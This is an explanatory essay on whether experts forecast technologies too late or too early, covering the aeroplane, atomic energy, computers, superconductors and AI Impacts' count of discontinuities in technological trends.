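Crews have lived on the International Space Station without a break since November 2000, and China has kept its own station occupied since 2022. But for more than half a century nobody went further than a few hundred kilometres above the Earth, apart from one private flight to 1,400 kilometres in 2024. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission and returned without landing. They travelled further from the Earth than anyone before them, beating the record set by the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970 by less than 2%. The American government aims for a Moon landing in 2028, and China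 for one by 2030.

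## Did the aeroplane, the atomic bomb and the computer surprise experts in the same way?

Experts made late forecasts about all three technologies, but for different reasons. The best-known argument against the aeroplane applied a sound physical law to the wrong question. Physicists who dismissed atomic energy in the 1930s were right about every nuclear reaction then known, but then two chemists found a new one. People who expected the world to need only a few computers understood the machines well but did not foresee how cheap they would become.

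### The aeroplane

Simon Newcomb, the leading American astronomer of the day, wrote "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" in 1903, after Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had failed to launch a full-sized aircraft over the Potomac. The essay is the last chapter of his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). Newcomb argued mainly that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He imagined a machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry a button. A copy twice the size might carry two or three buttons, but after enough doublings the machine can't lift itself. He doubted that any copy could carry a person.

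The law is correct, but a wing's lift also depends on its speed:

L = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. A machine twice as large needs twice as much lift from each square foot, which it gets by flying 1.41 times as fast. A copy a hundred times as large needs ten times the speed. Newcomb explained earlier in the essay that a flat surface moving fast enough could support any weight, but he left speed out when he compared sizes.

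Flying faster takes more power. Doubling an aeroplane's size multiplies the power it needs by about 11, but the same engine built at twice the size supplies less than eight times as much. Any design therefore has a maximum size, but Newcomb never calculated it.

The false premise was that a machine large enough for a person must be an enlarged copy of a small one. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could change the model. Newcomb agreed, and said that his law compared only machines of the same model. But he still concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and called this as complete a demonstration as physics could offer. Like Campbell's calculation about the Moon rocket, his argument ruled out only one approach.

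Newcomb also thought that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall as "a dead mass". Glider pilots had already solved this problem by tilting the wings up as they lost speed. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896.

The *New York Times* was more scornful. Its editorial of 9 October 1903, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, argued that if a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and one with no wings ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a flying machine. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. The number was a joke, but the comparison between engineering and evolution was serious. It was a bad comparison because engineers can measure a fault and correct it within weeks, whereas a species has to wait for useful variations to appear and spread.

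Wilbur Wright was far better informed, but he too expected flight to come later than it did. The glider he and his brother Orville tested in the summer of 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes his recollection of predicting that people would fly one day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he said he had predicted 50 years. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so his two versions roughly agree, and the thousand years is probably a later exaggeration.

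The Wright brothers had relied on published tables of air pressure. In their 1908 article for The Century, they reported that recognised authorities disagreed by 50% even about the force of the wind on a flat plate facing it. They built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty small wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. Much of what had looked like a lifetime's work was correcting wrong numbers, which they did within months. Their next glider, in 1902, made nearly a thousand flights.

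The aircraft that the Wrights flew on 17 December 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. Its longest flight that day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, so it was moving through the air at about 30 miles an hour. The Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a small petrol engine, whereas Newcomb had said that success would need something like a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity.

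The pessimists could point to some failed forecasts. The brothers recalled "high hope" between 1885 and 1900 that the age of flying was near. Then the inventor Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and Lilienthal and the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher died in their machines. Some forecasts were still too early after 1903. French aviators predicted that they would surpass the Wrights within three months. Two years later they had not, as Wilbur noted in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to an engineer who had encouraged the brothers. He still thought that an independent solution would take at least five years. Henri Farman did not fly a one-kilometre circuit in France until January 1908, more than two years after the Wrights had flown 24 miles.

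### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association in September 1933 that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, gives this wording. Newspapers often left out the qualifications. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine.

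Rutherford was talking about a new accelerator at Cambridge that fired protons at lithium. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. With protons of 1 MeV each, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got back. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) therefore calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context.

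In January 1936 Rutherford described what would change his mind. Slow neutrons were extraordinarily good at transforming nuclei because they carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. He said they would open up new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. Fission later met this condition because the reaction itself releases neutrons.

According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and deliberately played down the prospect to delay them. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930, Rutherford privately suggested to a senior British defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's security. But he also told an old friend that he slept soundly because, if atoms could be made to disintegrate on a large scale, it would have happened long ago on such an ancient planet.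 In fact, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained natural chain reactions about two billion years ago, as French scientists found in 1972.

Other eminent physicists were at least as doubtful. A newspaper reported in December 1934 that Albert Einstein thought the effort fruitless. In 1936 Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum theory, said that the goal seemed to get further away as physicists learned more about nuclear reactions.

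Other forecasters were optimists, and many of them had expected atomic energy too early. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and newspapers later calculated how far an ounce of it could drive a car. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought in 1924 that people would eventually release atomic energy, but only after travelling to the Moon; the first atomic bomb came 24 years before the first Moon landing.

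The Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave the most useful forecast, because it was conditional. In 1934 he said that using charged particles to release atomic energy looked like science fiction, but that if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons produced more neutrons, "one is all set". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction the year before and applied for a patent, but didn't know which element would sustain it.

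### From fission to the bomb

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts for a chemical reaction. Physicists in Rome had almost certainly split uranium in 1934, but thought they had made heavier elements.

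According to Badash and colleagues, fission shocked scientists because none of them was prepared to believe that an atom could break into large pieces. In four decades of experiments, physicists had only knocked small fragments off heavy atoms. Even the optimists were counting on improvements to reactions they already knew.

Each fission of uranium releases two or three neutrons. The reaction grows if, on average, more than one of them splits another nucleus, and dies out if fewer than one does. When the number of fissions doubles at each step, 80 doublings split nearly a kilogram of uranium in about a millionth of a second, releasing the energy of almost 20,000 tons of TNT. Below a certain amount of material, the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and there is no nuclear explosion at all.

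Many physicists saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was conceivable, but most thought it would be left to the next generation. Separating enough of the rare, easily split form of uranium seemed especially far off. That August, Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to go by boat. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

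Money explains much of this speed. In October 1939 a chemical company refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite for experiments. The American military provided $6,000 in early 1940, and the whole project eventually cost $2 billion. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised it could. Governments had not spent modest sums on the idea for decades beforehand, so there was no gradual improvement to extrapolate.

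Secrecy hid progress on the atomic bomb. American and British physicists largely stopped publishing on fission in 1940, so outsiders who relied on journals would have seen the subject go quiet just as the work expanded. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov correctly inferred from this silence that other countries were working on a bomb, and he warned Stalin in 1942.

### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

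American officials then had to forecast how long their monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush, whose later forecast about missiles was misleading, judged this well. In September 1944 he and the chemist James Conant told the Secretary of War that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said it could take as long as 20 years, partly because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore.

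In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the most probable date. This was also before the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, so its forecast was overconfident as well as too late. A CIA paper of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, repeated the old dates.

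Soviet engineers had found uranium ore in Central Asia and in occupied Germany, and spies had given them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. They also knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work, which nobody had known for certain in 1940.

### A jump in power but not in cost

Engineers rate explosives by relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT needed to match a unit mass of the explosive. Grace reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. If the earlier growth was exponential, the figure doubled about every 500 years. At that rate, the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,500 years.

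AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* used more exact data and found a jump of about 7,000 years, and more than 3,000 years under the other assumptions it tried. A straight line through the rounded figures above would give about three million years. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve because the trend before 1945 was so slow, but under any of these assumptions the jump is thousands of years or more.

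Cost looks quite different. The same study estimated the price of explosive energy in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Date | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT | 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | 1946 | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | 1946 | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons | 2013 | $400 |

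By this measure, the first atomic bombs were no better than TNT, but the evidence is weak. The 1920 prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb, and the estimate for making one more atomic bomb comes from a bomber pilot's remark that it cost about $25 million. The researchers had only two earlier prices, too few to calculate a trend.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search harder for small improvements there. But cost per ton of explosive isn't quite what an air force cares about. Delivering 20,000 tons of ordinary bombs would have taken more than 2,000 fully loaded B-29 bombers, while the atomic bomb needed only one. If the comparison had included the cost of aircraft, fuel and crews, it might well have shown a jump in cost-effectiveness too.

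### How many computers would the world need?

Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Nobody has found a record of it from that time. The story may come from his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had shown plans for its 701 computer to some 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and got 18. That forecast covered only one model and one sales trip, and it proved too low within months.

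Some experts did hold views like the one in the legend. Around 1950 Douglas Hartree, a British pioneer of scientific computing, said that three machines then being built could do all the calculations the country would ever need. That account comes from Vivian Bowden, who was trying to sell computers at the time and wrote the conversation down about 20 years later. Howard Aiken, who designed one of the first large American calculators, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if the same basic machine suited both differential equations and department-store bills. Within a few years, general-purpose computers were doing both.

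ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 30 tons. In March 1949 *Popular Mechanics* did publish the often-quoted forecast that future computers might have only 1,000 tubes and weigh perhaps a ton and a half. In 1956 an American company began selling the LGP-30, which had 113 tubes and weighed about 800 pounds.

The switch to electronics had brought a leap in speed. Aiken's electromechanical calculator of 1944 took about a third of a second to add two numbers, while ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second. But computers later spread without another such leap. The first commercial American computer, the UNIVAC of 1951, cost over a million dollars. The LGP-30 cost $47,000, the PDP-8 minicomputer of 1965 about $18,000, and the Altair kit of 1975 about $400. The cheapest machines were much less powerful than a UNIVAC built with the same technology would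 have been, but the entry price had halved about every two years.

A price that halves every two years falls by only 29% a year, but it falls 32-fold in ten years and about 1,000-fold in twenty. Each fall also makes computers worth buying for more tasks. Hartree counted the calculations that scientists needed in 1950 and divided them among the machines of 1950. He treated the amount of calculation as fixed, a mistake that even someone who knew exactly how fast prices would fall could have made.

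### Quotations that don't hold up

Watson's five computers often appear in lists of bad predictions beside several other doubtful quotations:

| Saying | Usual attribution | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible | Lord Kelvin, physicist, 1895 | No known source for these words, but Kelvin did write in 1896 that he had no faith in any flight except ballooning |
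| Everything that can be invented has been invented | Charles Duell, US patent commissioner, 1899 | No record that Duell said it; the humour magazine *Punch* printed the line as a joke around that time |
| Nobody needs a computer at home | Ken Olsen, computer manufacturer, 1977 | Olsen said something close to this, but later explained that he meant a computer that runs the house |
| 640 kilobytes of memory is enough for anybody | Bill Gates, Microsoft, 1981 | No record from the time, and Gates denies it |

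Retelling tends to make a forecast look worse. Rutherford's remark is repeated without its conditions and Woolley's without its point about money, while Wilbur Wright's estimate has changed from a lifetime to a thousand years. Anyone who uses such quotations to measure how late experts usually are will overestimate the delay.

### Forecasts from the same era that were too early

In 1950, the computer pioneer Alan Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would store about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, and would pass for a person with 30% of questioners after five minutes of conversation. Ordinary home computers did have about that much memory in 2000, but his conversation forecast was too early. Programs met that standard in controlled tests only in the mid-2020s.

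The success of fission raised hopes for other uses of nuclear energy. The United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft between 1946 and 1961 but never flew one. In 1955 the head of a vacuum-cleaner company predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within ten years.

Fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei, attracted more serious forecasts. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades scientists would find a way to release this energy under control. His forecast looked cautious because the Soviet Union had connected a small fission power station to its grid in 1954, only nine years after the first fission bomb, and the first hydrogen bomb had exploded in 1952.

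A fission reactor can run at room temperature because neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. The nuclei in fusion fuel are positively charged and repel one another, so a power station must heat the fuel to around 100 million degrees and hold it together long enough to react. A hydrogen bomb does this for an instant by using a fission bomb, which doesn't help engineers design a power station.

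In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who had built the accelerator that Rutherford was discussing in 1933, said he was 90% certain that a British machine called ZETA had produced fusion. His laboratory withdrew the claim within months. In December 2022 a fusion experiment at an American laboratory released 3.15 megajoules of energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Even if that counts as success, it came 47 years later than Bhabha had forecast. By December 2026 no fusion power station was supplying electricity.

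## How often does a technology jump ahead of its trend?

The atomic bomb and the V-2 are famous partly because they were surprising, so a list of such cases can't show how common jumps are. Measuring that requires counting jumps across many technologies, including dull ones. The largest attempt, an investigation that AI Impacts ran between 2015 and 2020, covered 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had a jump of over a century from a clear trend. The researchers were looking for jumps, though, so these proportions are probably too high for technology in general.

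### How the researchers chose and measured trends

AI Impacts began by looking for examples. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and offered a bounty. Discover magazine reported that the bounty was $50 to $500 for a strong historical case. The researchers received about ninety suggestions. According to AI Impacts, they had not examined, or had not finished examining, about fifty of these by the end of 2019.

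The researchers then had to choose what to measure for each suggestion. They could rate a cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, by the pounds it cleans per worker per day, the cost of cleaning or the number of injuries. The choice often depended on what data were available. They left out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and measures nearly identical to ones they already knew had jumped.

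At each new record, a researcher decided what the trend had been up to then. A record needed at least two earlier points to qualify as a jump. After one jump the researchers generally kept the old rate, but after two in a row they started a faster trend, so that a long burst of progress would not count as a long series of jumps. They called jumps of less than a century moderate and longer ones large. Katja Grace judged which jumps were robust.

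### What they found

AI Impacts gives these totals:

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

More than three-quarters of the jumps were not robust. Book production in Western Europe shows why. The data contain one figure every 50 or 100 years. Five of those figures are more than ten years ahead of the best-guess curve, including four that are more than a century ahead. Jumps this large aren't surprising when the points are so far apart, and Grace counts none of the five as robust.

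One event can cause jumps in several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for instance, set a record for passengers and another for military payloads. Only ten events caused all 14 of the large robust jumps:

| Event | Date | Record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
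| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
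| R-7 missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor | 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

The V-2 set an altitude record in 1942 that was 120 years ahead of the trend, but it is left out because that jump did not count as robust.

Some of the ten were of little use. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, until new owners used it to lay cables, including the second telegraph cable on the list. The first cable failed after about a month. But some famous inventions caused no robust jump in the trends that the group checked. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling because an earlier drug worked about as well, though it was far more unpleasant.

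On average, a trend had about one large robust jump every thousand years. This is the mean of the rates for the trends that the group thought it reasonable to compare, excluding those where it had looked at only one development. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a lower rate, about one jump every 5,000 years, because a few trends include thousands of ancient years with hardly any data. Large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but 14% of all progress.

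AI Impacts had earlier said that technologies rarely jump more than about ten years ahead of trend on measures people care about. After the full count, Grace thought such jumps were more common than this, "though still not that common".

### High-temperature superconductors

The highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911, with mercury, to 35 kelvin in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen superconducted at 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate, that 58-kelvin increase would have taken 141 years. It took one year, so the record jumped 140 years ahead of its trend.

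The 1986 discovery was 26 years ahead of the trend, but Grace doesn't count that jump as robust because earlier progress had been uneven. An advance to 105 kelvin in 1987 was a further jump of ten years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* fits a second line from 1986 to the end of its data and finds a rise of 5.7 kelvin a year, fourteen times the old rate. The data seem to include hydrogen sulphide, since a line from 35 kelvin in 1986 to that material's 203 kelvin in 2015 rises by a similar 5.8 kelvin a year. Hydrogen sulphide superconducts at that temperature only under more than a million times atmospheric pressure.

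Whether the faster progress lasted depends on whether materials under high pressure count. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and then did not change for more than thirty years. Under high pressure, the record rose to 164 kelvin in 1994 and 260 in 2019. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) then reported a compound that superconducts at 298 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room. The high-pressure record has therefore risen by roughly 4.3 kelvin a year since 1994.

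Deng and colleagues broke the record for superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure by squeezing the 133-kelvin material in a diamond press at 4.2 kelvin and quickly releasing the pressure. The sample then superconducted at up to 151 kelvin. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* explains that the atoms have no time to relax fully, and that small defects appear to hold the new state in place. The state is fragile, and warming one sample to room temperature lowered its limit from 147 to 143 kelvin.

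The gain of 18 kelvin in 33 years is 0.55 kelvin a year, close to the rate before 1986. It isn't a jump by AI Impacts' rules either. The ordinary-pressure record rose by an average of 1.6 kelvin a year between 1911 and 1993, and at that rate it would have risen by about 50 kelvin in 33 years. Engineers who wanted to build power lines or magnets saw seven years of very fast progress followed by a long pause, while physicists studying superconductivity at any pressure saw a lasting change in the rate of progress.

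### Does a jump bring faster progress?

For forecasting, the most important finding is the link that Grace noticed between jumps and changes of slope, which came together in 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change. If the two were unrelated, only about eight of those 15 trends would have had a jump at all. The changes could be enormous:

| Record | Rate before | Rate after | Advance at about that time |
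|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | First jet-propelled cars |
| Airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 |
| Brightest artificial light | about 0.5% a year | 90% a year | Argon flashes, 1943 |
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years | Printing press |

Part of this link is arithmetic. If a technology starts progressing twenty times as fast, the first year at the new rate brings twenty years of progress at the old rate, which counts as a jump of 19 years. A large enough increase in the rate of progress will therefore look like a jump at the next record. The 15 trends also aren't fully independent, since several measure nearly the same thing.

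A forecaster also needs to know how often a change of slope follows a jump. Of the 20 trends with a jump of any size, 14 (70%) had a change of slope next to a jump. The proportion of individual jumps with a change of slope next to them must be lower, because most of these trends had several jumps.

The faster progress that follows a jump may not last. Jet-propelled cars took the land speed record to about 600 mph in 1965. If the record had kept rising at the new rate of 164 mph a year, it would have passed 5,800 mph by 1997, when the actual record was 763 mph. The brightness of artificial light, by contrast, kept growing at its new, faster rate for 65 years, as physicists built more and more intense lasers.

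In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) describes a related pattern in the AI Impacts cases, in which the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical value, but the technology then improves very quickly. The first Atlantic cable is a good example. Korzekwa had not rigorously checked how widely the pattern holds, but thought it likely to be general enough to be useful.

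*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides independent evidence that advances come in clusters. Yin and Wang collected 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1, and recorded which attempts beat the previous best. In every field, a new record was more likely soon after another, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next was likely to take.

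One explanation for why records tend to follow one another is that some people start afresh with a new design, while others change one component of the best existing design. Once someone improves one component, people can move on to the next, until the easy refinements run out. In one test of this explanation, a series of programming contests, entrants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading solution as when the organisers hid it.

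Yin and Wang measure time in attempts, not years, so the clusters aren't just periods when more people were trying. But they count every record equally, however small the improvement. Their work supports the idea that progress leads to more progress, but it doesn't measure how often a technology jumps a century ahead of its trend.

Electronic components, by contrast, have often improved in sudden jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million entries from two distributors' catalogues to track the best products on sale each year. In a detailed study of 29 properties, they counted an episode of advance whenever the leading products improved by more than about 26% from one observation to the next. Of the 63 episodes, 49 lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the improvement over three years came in the first year, compared with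 the 33% expected if progress had been even.

The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because every three-year period starts with an unusually good year, and the next year is likely to be more ordinary. Even so, one big step in these products was seldom followed by others, possibly because a better version of an existing component doesn't open up a new family of designs the way the first ceramic superconductors did.

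M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the advances, using 204 properties and only data from earlier years. Their simplest model used each property's own history and had a Brier score of 0.098. Adding twenty indicators of competition and product variety made the forecasts worse, at 0.105. Advances occurred in 262 of 2,393 cases, or 11%. Neither model beat the 0.0975 that someone who knew that rate would have scored by assigning it to every case.

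### Where jumps were common and where they were absent

Jumps were concentrated in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Buyers may like these qualities, but they aren't the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. Trends in the size of objects had more than five each. Jumps also clustered in speed across the Atlantic, which accounted for four of the ten events behind the large robust jumps. Aircraft and missiles had been improving for years before they had the range to cross, and they beat the old record as soon as they did.

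Size may jump so easily because builders seldom make the largest thing they can, so anyone willing to pay for something larger can skip several steps. The tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Egyptian builders then reached 62.5 metres with the Pyramid of Djoser and 146.5 metres about a century later. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. A reader discussing *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* said that building height "really didn't track underlying tech at all".

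Several technical records were smooth. The researchers found no jump of ten years in any of the following:

- the capacity of telecommunications multiplied by distance, from 1840 to 2015
- the total capacity of cables under the Atlantic, from 1956 to 2018
- three measures of the performance of particle accelerators
- the rating of the best chess program, from 1984 to 2018

Chess was so regular that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph.

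AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. The winning programs mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut that to about 16%. A much larger jump was hardly possible, because at 2.4 percentage points a year, a jump of ten years would have meant an error rate of zero. AI Impacts also tried two scales without this limit and found no jump on them either, but two years of data are very little to draw a trend from. The chess result has a similar weakness, because a jump of a century would have required about three times as much progress as the whole 34-year record contains.

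Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect broad measures to be smoother than narrow ones. If progress is the sum of many separate contributions, a leap in one is diluted in the total. If every part has to work, the parts that haven't improved limit the whole. Telecommunications capacity fits this argument, but Grace points out that the eight trends closest to basic physics, which should depend on few parts, weren't especially jumpy. The group also had only three measures of a technology's overall value, all with poor data, so the absence of jumps in them is weak evidence.

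### Testing the count

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in a third of its trends, but it had picked trends that somebody thought might contain one, and it describes the result as a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Relying mostly on their Wikipedia articles, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, equal to 24% of the 50 technologies.

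Sempere guessed that proper data would confirm a third of the twelve jumps as large and robust. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or roughly 10% allowing for the uncertainty. An AI Impacts researcher replied with a partial check. The group had already investigated seven technologies that Sempere rated as having big jumps, and had found a jump in three. At that rate, about five of the twelve would be confirmed.

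About 10% of technologies show a large robust jump when they aren't selected for having jumped, compared with 32% when they are. The 10% figure is rough. It comes from a Wikipedia list, which favours famous technologies and mixes single products, such as condoms, with whole fields, such as robotics, in which something is bound to have jumped. Sempere also relied on personal judgement and counted transistors as a big jump, although the type of transistor that later became dominant was worse than its rivals in its first years.

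Sempere found that the technologies that jumped took an average of 88 years to do so, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. This suggests that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1% chance of jumping each year, and one picked at random has about a 0.1% chance. AI Impacts also found an average of 0.1%, but it defined trends and jumps differently, so the agreement may be luck.

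Park and Magee suspect that missing data could create false jumps. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts warns that these jumps could easily come from its own ignorance of such early machines. Missing data is less likely to explain the jumps in missiles or nuclear weapons, because their predecessors are well documented.

The number of jumps also depends on the curve used for the trend. Measured against a straight line or an exponential, the size of the largest British warships between 1637 and 1876 jumped eleven times by one measure and six times by another, together about a fifth of all the jumps in the investigation. Neither measure shows any jumps against a hyperbola. All 17 were moderate, so removing them leaves the list of ten almost unchanged. Only the *Great Eastern* drops out, because its lead shrinks to little more than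 a decade.

However, the hyperbola made a poor forecast, because it reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* found that nobody built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, 41 years after its launch. A shipbuilder who relied on the hyperbola in 1850 would have made accurate forecasts for about ten years and then greatly overestimated the size of ships.

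The choice of measure can change the answer even more than the choice of curve. The Eiffel Tower, opened in 1889, was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, which had hardly risen since the pyramids. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, it was the largest jump in communication the researchers found, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

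One critic, commenting on Sempere's count, concluded from such cases that the distinction between sudden and steady progress is almost useless, because a historian with enough digging and hindsight can find some variable that rose smoothly before any upheaval, including the industrial revolution. The critic proposed asking instead whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. For example, European ships appeared suddenly to the Aztecs, although Europeans had improved them gradually.

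Sempere replied that this objection didn't apply because the count treated rapid progress as a jump even when intermediate versions existed. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War. It still made Sempere's list because massive state funding compressed the work into a few years and German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it. Sempere added that if a historian made some jumps look smooth, the 24% figure would be too low.

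Grace notes that anyone can define as many similar trends as they like, so the number of jumps means little by itself. To address this, AI Impacts chose measures that people have some reason to care about, and counted events as well as trends. Defining more similar trends doesn't increase the count of ten events, but a different choice of measures would still have produced a different list.

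## Do technology forecasts err more often by being too late or too early?

Researchers reviewing old lists of predicted inventions often find that at least half had not appeared by the expected date. Those forecasts were too early, which doesn't fit the idea that experts usually expect breakthroughs later than they arrive. But most of these reviews could not detect forecasts that were too late, and in a few fields, especially solar power, forecasts were too late year after year.

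### Why famous mistakes are a poor sample

Lee De Forest's claim that nobody would ever land on the Moon is famous because people later did. When nobody builds a promised invention, no such event reminds people of the forecast. Collections of foolish quotations therefore tend to overrepresent failed predictions that something would never happen, compared with failed predictions that it would happen soon.

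Suppose experts make 1,000 forecasts, 500 that some invention will exist within twenty years and 500 that it won't. If 300 of the first group and 50 of the second turn out wrong, the forecasts that were too early outnumber those that were too late by six to one. But someone who collects only dismissals of inventions that now exist will find the 50 that were too late and none that were too early.

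Other writers instead collect forecasts that were too optimistic, such as the underwater cities and helicopter commuting in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. The essay accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but names mobile phones and computers as exceptions. Neither kind of collection can show which mistake is more common. To find out, someone has to score every forecast in a set of old ones, including the dull ones.

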